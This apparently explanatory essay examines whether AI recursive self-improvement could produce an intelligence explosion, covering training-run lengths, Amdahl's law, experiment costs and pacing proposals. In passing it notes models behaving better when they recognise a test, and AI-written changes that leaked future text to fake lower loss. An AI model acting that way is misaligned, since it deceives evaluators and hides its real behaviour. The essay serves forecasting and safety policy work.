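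Pretraining runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, doubling roughly every two years. For a broader set of notable models going back to 2010, it found growth of 1.2 times a year. Laboratories have lengthened training to make models more capable, even though better methods would have let them train an equally capable model in less time.

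Release gaps are also an imperfect measure of generation time, because laboratories start work on one model before finishing the last. Suppose each model needs six weeks of research and then six weeks of training, and research on the next model starts when training begins. A new model then appears every six weeks. But each model is still in training while researchers plan its successor, so they can only use the model before it to help them. Each round of feedback therefore takes twelve weeks. Generation time can't be worked out from public release dates, and Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report it, especially for pretraining and for post-training with automatically checked rewards.

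### What faster thinking can't shorten

Suppose a round of improvement takes twelve weeks, with six weeks of thinking and coding followed by six weeks of running tests and training. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, that half takes 0.6 weeks and the round takes 6.6, so rounds finish only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking and coding took no time, the round would still take six weeks, and the pace would only double.

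Amdahl's law describes how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. The computer designer Gene Amdahl formulated it for programs that run on several processors at once. If the steps that take up a share p of the original time become s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. However large s gets, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that once AI has taken over 95% of a process, the other 5% can limit its speed, whether that is taste, creativity or bureaucracy. That is true, but if the remainder takes 5% of the original time, the process could still run up to twenty times faster, which would cut the twelve-week round to about four days. The law is a strong argument against a hard takeoff only if a large part of each round can't be shortened, such as the half in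 the example. The essay also grants that AI might find entirely new ways of working that avoid the bottlenecks, though it expects this to take time as well.

Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to chip design in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so the engineers couldn't learn from the hardware. He thought it badly wrong to expect chips to then improve ten times as fast. The engineers would wait less for their simulations but wouldn't think any faster. In Solomonoff's example, the engineers run on the chips, so faster chips also speed up their thinking.

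Amdahl's law applies to the length of a round, not to how much each round achieves. A laboratory could keep its rounds at twelve weeks and use the faster AI to do ten times as much thinking in each. If this raised the gain per round from 20% to 100%, ability would grow about twentyfold a year instead of about 2.2-fold. Whether extra thinking can raise the gain that much depends on how many of the resulting ideas the laboratory can test.

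The law also assumes that the six slow weeks stay slow. Better research might shorten them too, by finding methods that need less training.

### Spending efficiency on shorter training

Forethought answers the objection that training takes too long by arguing that a laboratory can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Suppose a run takes two months and better methods make training thirty times as efficient. The laboratory could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about twenty days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If it keeps dividing its gains this way, both the research and the training get faster.

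Forethought estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, the same figure as in the accelerating case of the earlier table. Halving the training time takes one more doubling, so the pace doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally much larger in extreme scenarios. If a single doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

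Forethought's spreadsheet model shows a larger delay. The model starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the months until the model reaches infinity for different lengths of the first training run.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
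|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long if the first training run takes 100 days. The 20% estimate differs because it assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so training is already quick when AI takes over. In the spreadsheet, they start shortening runs only at that point. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training still takes about three months when AI takes over, and much more plausible if it takes a month or less.

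Even the spreadsheet may overestimate the speed of improvement, because it assumes the laboratory can keep adding training to an existing model, with new methods making each day's training more effective. Its projection can still reach infinity because it has no separate rounds. A laboratory that had to start each model from scratch would wait longer for its gains.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to think laboratories would choose shorter runs if progress sped up. For a laboratory that wants the best possible model by a certain date, starting later leaves less time to train but allows better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the best length for the run is 1/g years. With Epoch AI's more recent estimates, in which methods improve threefold and chips 1.35-fold a year, this gives 8.6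 months. If methods improved ten times as fast, so that a decade's progress took a year, the best length would fall to about a month.

The trend towards longer runs is weak evidence against the reply because it comes from a period when progress was slower. Epoch AI expects runs to reach their longest worthwhile length around 2027 on current trends. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the theory with past training runs and found that their lengths fit all but the shortest of its upper limits. But the data did not support the theory's account of how developers choose the length of a run.

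A shorter training run also has to be technically possible. Training is a long series of small updates to the model, each starting from the result of the one before. A laboratory can spread the calculations for one update over many chips, but it has to make the updates in order. Forethought's estimate assumes that laboratories can spread the work widely enough, and Forethought says retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if they can't.

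Tests would then become the main delay. Suppose the six slow weeks in the earlier example are four weeks of training and two of tests. If better methods cut training to one week and AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the round takes 3.6 weeks instead of 12, which is 3.3 times as fast. Even if thinking, coding and training took no time, the two weeks of tests would limit the speed-up to six times.

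Forethought suggests avoiding long training runs by using better scaffolds and prompts, short bouts of post-training or direct changes to existing models. It admits that these might all stop yielding gains, and that returns to research might not stay above one if runs keep getting shorter. Its reply shows that long training runs would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But it gives no reason to think that rounds can shrink without limit, and Ord expects them to reach a minimum length well before the singularity in the equations.

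### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, people do nearly all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, until AI approaches some ceiling on its ability. This assumes that each round multiplies ability by the same factor. If each round only added a fixed amount, growth would be linear once rounds reached their minimum length.

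For example, suppose every round makes AI 40% more capable, the first round takes twelve months, and no round can take less than one. At the start, capability grows by 40% a year. Once rounds take a month, it grows about 57-fold a year. Reaching one-month rounds takes less than two years if each round is half as long as the one before, and about nine years if each is only 10% shorter.

The middle phase could easily mislead forecasters. In the version where rounds halve, someone who saw them take twelve months, six months and three months might predict that AI's capability would become infinite at the end of the second year. By then, rounds would have reached their one-month minimum, and AI would be only 5.4 times as capable as at the start. Ord points out that the growth rate rises more slowly towards the end of this phase, so a curve that fits the early part well will eventually predict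 too much growth.

In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. Even without one, the final exponential could be fast enough for a hard takeoff. At a 40% gain per round, a thousandfold gain takes 21 rounds. That is almost two years if the shortest possible round takes a month, or about five months if it takes a week.

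## What it costs to test a candidate improvement

Testing a candidate improvement takes time and chips, however quickly AI thinks. The filter from the earlier example, which removes repetitive web pages from a model's training text, can first be tested in a small comparison. Testing it in a full training run takes far more time and chips, so a laboratory wants to reject bad candidates early.

### From a small run to a full one

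Testing a change on a small model is cheap. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models proposed changes to the training of a very small model, wrote the code and were given the results. Each pretraining test took 25 minutes on eight chips, or about 3.3 chip-hours. Epoch AI assumes that an hour on an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2024, cost $1.50 to $3. At those prices, one test costs $5 to $10.

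Most candidates fail even at this stage. The unchanged recipe gave a loss of 3.255, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The new algorithms that Claude 4.5 Opus proposed averaged 3.419 and GPT-5's averaged 3.894, both worse than the unchanged recipe. The best one, from Opus, reached 3.141.

A single comparison can mislead because two runs of the same recipe start from different random numbers and end with slightly different losses. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the filter lowers the loss by 0.01. To detect that gain 80% of the time (the test's power) while passing only 5% of useless changes, the laboratory needs about 13 runs with the filter and 13 without. If the gain were half as large, it would need about 50 of each. Small gains therefore take many runs to confirm, although the laboratory can reuse one set of baseline runs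 for many candidates.

Repeating a test at one model size doesn't show whether a gain survives in a larger model. A better starting point that saves 1,000 training steps, for example, shortens a 10,000-step run by a tenth but a million-step run by only a thousandth. Laboratories therefore repeat the comparison at several sizes. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of text, so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, needs about a hundred times as much compute. Some changes also help only at large scale, and a small test would wrongly reject them.

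Changes can also interfere with each other. Two filters that each save 20% of training compute may save only 22% together if they remove mostly the same pages. Ten candidates can be combined in 1,024 ways, far too many to try. Training once with all ten and then once with each one left out takes only eleven runs, not counting repeats. This finds candidates that add nothing to the other nine, but it can miss more complicated interactions.

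Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's full training run took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. A run on 70,000 of these chips for 120 days would cost about $400 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is forty million times as much as a $10 test. Few laboratories would pay for a second run without the filter just to measure its effect, so they can usually only compare the full run's result with predictions from smaller runs.

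### How laboratories divide their compute

Final training runs account for a minority of what laboratories spend on compute for research and development. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost amortized over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which gave $2 billion for research in 2024 and $5 billion in total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of the final runs behind released models at 9.6%.

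Denain and Wu then looked at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent and 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai spent. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and leaving out that model family lowers it to about 12%.

Part of the remaining 77% to 90% paid for basic research, for generating training data and for models that the companies never released, rather than for testing candidates. Spending also overstates experiments' share of the calculation, because their chips spend more time idle between runs or after a crash. If final runs took 10% of spending and used their chips twice as efficiently as everything else, they would still do only about 18% of the calculation.

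More recent figures are incomplete. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues list how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers as one of the biggest unknowns in judging whether self-improvement can sustain itself.

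The split also roughly indicates how much knowing the results in advance would be worth. Denain and Wu point out that if exploration accounts for most of the cost, a competitor that learns what works could reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. An AI that could reliably predict which changes would work would let its own laboratory make similar savings. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, doing only the final runs would have cut compute spending about tenfold, though some of the skipped work, such as generating data, would still have been necessary.

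### A thousand free ideas

Suppose AI proposes 1,000 changes without using any compute, and 20 of them really help. The laboratory gives each one a small test that takes one unit of compute. With 80% power, the test passes 16 of the 20 good changes. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also passes 49 of the 980 useless ones, so about three quarters of the 65 that pass are useless. If a confirming run takes 100 units, confirming all 65 takes 6,500. Adding the 1,000 units for the small tests brings the total to 7,500, or about 470 for each of the 16 real improvements.

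Even if ideas took no compute to generate, finding each improvement would still require as much testing. If the laboratory's chips provide 7,500 units of compute a month, it finds 16 improvements a month, and another thousand ideas would have to wait to be tested. Better ideas would help much more. If 100 of the 1,000 changes were good, each improvement would take about 170 units to find. If the AI proposed 10,000 changes and only 50 were good, each would take about 1,600.

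The laboratory can also save a lot by repeating the small test before it runs the confirmation tests. Retesting the 65 changes that passed takes only 65 units. About 13 of the good changes and two of the bad ones pass again, which brings the total down to about 200 units per improvement. So the original example exaggerates the problem if bad changes pass only by luck.

Repeating a small test is much less effective at screening out changes that really help small models but not large ones. If 30 of the 49 bad candidates are of this kind, about 24 of those 30 would also pass the second test, and each improvement would take about 380 units to find. How much testing slows research therefore depends on how often gains disappear at larger scale, which can only be measured with runs at several scales.

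### Changes that are cheap or expensive to check

The example assumes that every candidate costs the same to test, but real costs vary enormously. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. To check a faster kernel, a laboratory runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, compares the outputs and times both, without having to train a model. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies, including his own, have used AI for years to make such operations more efficient.

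Changes to inference, the process of running a finished model, also take fairly little compute to test. For example, storing the model's internal numbers with fewer digits makes the model faster but slightly alters its answers. A laboratory can measure how much worse the answers get by testing an existing model on benchmark questions.

These gains contribute directly to recursive self-improvement, because more AI researchers can run on the same chips when models are more efficient. But better kernels can only use speed the chips already have. Denain and Wu assume in their cost estimates that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. Even perfect kernels would then speed up the same calculations only about three to seven times. Larger gains would require doing fewer calculations, using better chips or finding new training methods.

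A new architecture (the design of the network itself) is expensive to test because the laboratory has to train models from scratch at several sizes. Testing abilities that show only on long tasks is expensive because it requires many long attempts. Suppose a change raises an AI agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks from 50% to 55%. At the same power and false-alarm rate as before, detecting this takes about 1,200 attempts with each version, or nearly 20,000 hours of agent work. With enough chips, all the attempts can run at once, but the test still takes as long as a single task, which is eight hours here and would be a month for month-long tasks.

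Alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, is even harder to test. There is often no correct answer to compare the model's behaviour with, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. Detecting rare failures also takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to situations like the ones they tried.

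AI would therefore probably speed up research unevenly. It could quickly find many improvements to speed and cost, while improvements in alignment and in performance on long tasks would take much longer to confirm. If laboratories kept pace with the improvements that are quicker to confirm, they would run more capable systems with less evidence about how those systems behave.

### When a high score is a fault in the test

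A test also selects for anything that raises the score, including luck and faults in the test. If a laboratory tests 1,000 useless candidates once each, chance alone makes the best of them look more than three standard deviations better than average. Testing that candidate again usually shows that it was only lucky. But retesting doesn't reveal a fault in the test itself, because the same fault will raise a candidate's score again.

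Si and colleagues ran into this problem several times while developing their system. Some AI-written changes leaked information about upcoming text into the small model's predictions. A model that can see the next word doesn't have to predict it, so its loss falls without any improvement in the model. They fixed this by locking the test settings and making the model predict one piece of text at a time. For their other task, post-training a model to solve mathematics problems, they kept the scoring code in a file that the AI could not open.

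Selection can also narrow the search without any cheating. Si and colleagues trained a model to propose better ideas by rewarding it according to how the ideas scored in tests. This reward raised the average score but not the best one, although a research programme needs a few excellent ideas more than a good average. At the start, 51 of the 128 pretraining ideas in a batch were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. The reward was zero for an idea whose code failed to run, so simple ideas that nearly always ran were a safe choice.

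### Ways to test less

People who expect fast progress can reply that better AI will also make testing more efficient, for example by extrapolating from small runs. Suppose a laboratory tests a candidate at three sizes, using 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, when a full run would use 10,000. Together, one run at each size uses about 1% of the compute of a full run. If the candidate saves 20% of training compute at all three sizes, it will probably save a similar share at full size. If the saving falls from 20% to 12% to 4% as the runs get larger, it will probably disappear at full size.

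Extrapolation is most useful for loss, which usually falls smoothly as training compute rises. It is less reliable for particular abilities, and the largest extrapolation is the hardest to check because doing so needs a full-size run. Si and colleagues showed that AI can carry out the stages of testing that need little compute, but they did not test whether their best ideas also work at larger scale or on other data.

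AI could also predict which ideas will work before anyone tests them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had performed better. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training data. With the help of a system that looked up earlier papers, the model chose correctly 77% of the time. Leading models without this training did no better than guessing.

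Wen and colleagues also compared their system with 25 human experts on 45 pairs about language models. Groups of five experts voted on each pair and got 22 right, while the system got 29. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raised the experts' score to 27. These differences are small for 45 pairs, but the experts' scores suggest that predicting results is hard for people too. On 35 unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about, the system was right 63.6% of the time. That figure is probably a better guide to its accuracy on new research than the 77%.

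Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got 77.1% on a similar task with a much smaller model, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. A version that explained its choices got 71.35%. Their main test used ideas from the same years as the training examples, so it shows less about predicting future results than Wen and colleagues' test does. They also tested the model on more recent results from other fields and on Wen and colleagues' pairs, and report that its skill carried over.

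The table applies such predictions to the 1,000 free ideas. It assumes that a predictor with 77% accuracy correctly classifies 77% of the good changes and 77% of the useless ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the small test's. Choosing between two published ideas may well be easier than finding 20 good changes among 1,000, so the rows with predictors are probably optimistic.

| Method | Confirming runs | Total units | Improvements found | Units per improvement |
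|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small test | 65 | 7,500 | 16 | 470 |
| Two small tests | 15 | 2,590 | 13 | 200 |
| 64% predictor, one small test | 28 | 3,150 | 10 | 310 |
| 77% predictor, one small test | 24 | 2,600 | 12 | 210 |
| 77% predictor, two small tests | 10 | 1,310 | 10 | 130 |
| Perfect predictor, no small tests | 20 | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |

Prediction helps considerably, even at today's accuracy. But as long as each improvement needs its own confirming run, it will take at least 100 units, so even perfect prediction reduces the units needed per improvement by less than a factor of five compared with the first row. To get below 100, a laboratory would have to make confirming runs smaller, confirm several changes in one run, or trust a prediction enough to skip the run. Skipping the run would be reasonable if predictions were nearly always right, but an accuracy of 64% or 77% is far too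 low.

A laboratory can also use the results of past experiments to choose better new ones. Si and colleagues tested 80 pretraining ideas per round. In early rounds, half of the ideas combined or varied previous winners and half were new, and the share based on winners grew over time. With GPT-5, this method found better recipes than testing the same number of independent ideas. Over ten rounds, it reduced the time needed to train the small model to a fixed loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. All 800 tests would have cost roughly $4,000 to $8,000 at the prices above.

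With the models of late 2025, the search had clear limits. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better recipes as the rounds went on, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet soon stopped improving. On the mathematics task, the search reached 69.4% accuracy, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. On the pretraining task, it fell far short of the best human recipe, which took 2.1 minutes, even though every test took less than half an hour. Newer models may do much better.

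Running tests in parallel saves time but not compute. When Si and colleagues trained their idea-proposing model, they ran batches of 128 pretraining tests on 1,024 chips. A batch took about 25 minutes. Eight chips running the tests one after another would have taken 53 hours and used the same number of chip-hours. Each round of search uses the results of the last, so ten rounds take at least four hours however many chips are available. More AI labour can't make up for a shortage of chips unless it finds ways to learn as much from fewer runs.

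### Safety tests and deliberate waiting

Some tests on a finished model are automatic and quick, but outside reviews can take months. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff from the evaluation group METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR was studying how fast AI research was speeding up at the company, not deciding whether to approve a model, but the study gives an idea of how long a careful outside assessment takes.

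On 5 November, the group also published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It came out sixteen weeks after 15 July. If a new generation of models arrived every month, an outside review on that schedule would be more than three generations behind.

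Laboratories could deal with this by slowing down until the tests are finished. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In a November essay, he proposed laws that would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The laws would also require government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test frontier models.

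Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and that a government agency be able to extend the wait. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for capabilities research. Safety tests can run during this time, so the wait adds little delay if they would have taken two weeks anyway.

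The same wait matters more when rounds are short. A 14-day wait would lengthen the twelve-week round in the earlier example to 14 weeks, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to almost 25. If a round otherwise took only a week, the same waits would make it three times or almost fourteen times as long. A wait in every round would also set a minimum round length, which rules out singular growth under Ord's theorem, but it wouldn't limit how much a model improves per round.

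A company can continue its research during a waiting period by using its previous model. A series of small upgrades might avoid the wait if none of them counted as significantly more capable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. His estimates of their effect on dates assume that a wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

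Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, and that it has held back full internal use of one frontier model. Amodei said the pretraining delay had let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

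The pretraining delay's effect on the speed of research is uncertain. Lifland points out that other research continues, and thinks the 14-day wait would have a greater effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on post-training anyway. Amodei's essay presents the delay as a deliberate choice, but a company could choose to delay pretraining and also use the time for post-training it had already planned.

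The 14-day wait has also drawn criticism for being far too short. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which rapid self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude models, so the waits would add only 84 days in total. Amodei called even six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone could lose its lead, which is a reason to legally require all of them to wait.

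## Whether better algorithms are getting harder to find

Cheaper tests help only while there are still good candidates to test. In most industries economists have studied, new ideas have become much harder to find, and progress has continued only because research has grown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some output, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working on it. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker.

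Computer chips are a well-known case of falling research productivity. The density of transistors doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. Research productivity had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of about 7% a year. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity had fallen further, by a factor of 41, because growth had also slowed.

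Progress can stay steady while each researcher achieves less, as long as the number of researchers rises fast enough. Even then, r can be well above one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density, so r was about five. For the whole economy, r is roughly a third. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, and research productivity fell at similar rates, but r was above the threshold for acceleration for chips and far below it for the whole economy.

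One popular test of whether a takeoff is coming compares the pace of AI improvement with the growth of research spending. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a LessWrong post from the time of GPT-4, recommends this comparison. The comparison is sensible, but the post also counts it as evidence against a takeoff if progress continues only because spending grows exponentially, since spending has to level off eventually. In a takeoff, however, the extra research effort would come from the AI's own gains and not from larger budgets, so the test should look at how much progress each doubling of effort produces. Chip density kept growing only because research spending grew exponentially, yet it had an r of five.

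### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency. They compare models of different ages and sizes, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. Any error in the compute figures therefore causes an error in the efficiency estimate. If a model used twice as much compute as outsiders think, its true efficiency is half their estimate.

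*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted an equation to more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023. The equation predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it trained on and the year. The paper found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. But the data were also consistent with halving times of about 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

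Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also list two estimates for the whole process of making a model, including post-training. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put the gain at 3.5-fold a year, and Ho (2026), in a later article for Epoch AI, put it at tenfold.

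Much of the difference comes from what the estimates cover. A study of pretraining loss leaves out reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg (2025), also at Epoch AI, estimated that the switch to such models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, although the models cost more to run. An estimate that includes the switch will show faster progress than one that doesn't. The recent estimates are also less certain, because outsiders know little about how much compute models since 2024 have used.

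### Gains that grow with scale

Statistical estimates like these don't show which inventions produced the gains. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers, the 2017 network design that nearly all current language models use. They replaced modern components, such as the optimiser (the rule for updating the model during training), with older ones and measured how much compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss.

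Most of the components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements since the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough published figures for three things they had not tested: better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parts for each token. That raised the total to about 76. They calculated that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a total of 22,000 for the same period.

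The separate improvements would have saved a factor of 21.7 if their effects had simply multiplied, but the combination achieved only about two thirds of the expected number of doublings. This shortfall matters because laboratories hope to accumulate many such gains. Willison (2026) quotes what appears to be a statement by Anthropic about "compute multipliers", which are changes that get more out of the same compute. According to the statement, these multipliers "stack", and Claude will eventually find them by itself at a growing rate.

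To explain the gap between 76 and 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. When they extended the two trends to the compute budgets of 2023, an early Transformer had a 352-fold advantage. Modern and early Transformers, by contrast, improved with scale at almost the same rate.

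They also calculated that correcting the balance between model size and training text, as laboratories did around 2022, gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. The remaining improvements gave a further 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying all three factors gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues considered whether newer methods make loss fall faster as models grow. A version of their equation in which all progress took this form predicted results only about as well as versions with no algorithmic progress, so they concluded that the effect was negligible. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence, since they trained LSTMs and Transformers under the same conditions. But their largest figures depend on extending trends from tiny models to training runs many thousands of times larger, and nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers. When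 they varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the Transformer and the 2022 correction still accounted for most of the gain.

### If training compute stops growing

Some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may then come from growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as a plain Transformer. If training compute stopped growing, their advantage over LSTMs would stop growing too. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

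Cunningham and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a better algorithm only raises the amount of compute a laboratory can use well. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would soon gain nothing from such improvements, so a software-only takeoff would be impossible, even though efficiency had appeared to rise every year while compute was growing.

The real results are less discouraging for a laboratory that already has a lot of compute. At 2023 scale, replacing 2012 methods with 2023 methods cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3,360, whether or not compute is still growing. But the gains would arrive very unevenly. Apart from the Transformer, the improvements in that total multiply to less than ten. Even if they all came in the six years after 2017, that is only about 1.5-fold a year, or 1.9-fold with the rough figures for data and tokens. A new design that was as large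 an advance as the Transformer could then bring a several-hundredfold gain at once.

With fixed chips, a hard takeoff might therefore depend on whether AI can find rare inventions of that size. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such inventions may look modest in small tests, and some might even make small models worse. Algorithms have improved much more slowly for small models. For a training run of 10^16 operations, they estimate that better algorithms may have cut the computation needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

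### From two growth rates to r

Because r is defined in doublings, when algorithmic efficiency grows steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows tenfold in a year, it doubles 3.3 times. If research effort triples in the same year, it doubles 1.6 times, so r is about 2.1.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If effort triples each year, the estimates of progress give the following values.

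| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale of 2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Ho (2026), the whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Uncertainty about this growth rate alone means that progress could either fizzle out quickly or accelerate strongly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software-driven explosion would occur, more than all the other parameters in the model combined.

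Research effort may also be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grows fivefold a year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency gives an r of only 0.7, and a tenfold gain gives 1.4. Combining a recent estimate of progress with an older estimate of effort may therefore overstate r. The calculation also assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate, which would no longer be true once an acceleration began.

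Earlier estimates of r mostly measured research effort by counting people. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed the available methods, tried them on cases from the productivity of whole economies to software research, and called the task "riddled with difficulties". At Forethought, Eth and Davidson compared software progress in several fields of computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers grew, which puts r above one.

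Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates of r were above one for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges were wide enough that r could easily be below one. They also used figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025, when spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff grew 2.3-fold. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency growing threefold a year, r is 0.96, before any correction for a shortage of experiment compute.

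If only OpenAI's staff counted as research effort, the same figures would give an r of about 1.3. Compute has grown faster than staff, so leaving it out makes research look more productive. Estimates of r above one that count only people may therefore be too high.

### How much better research each better model buys

An r of one is enough for steady exponential growth only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues tested this link with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model needs roughly 15% more effective compute to score one point higher. If r is one, each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to sustain the loop. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so using it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

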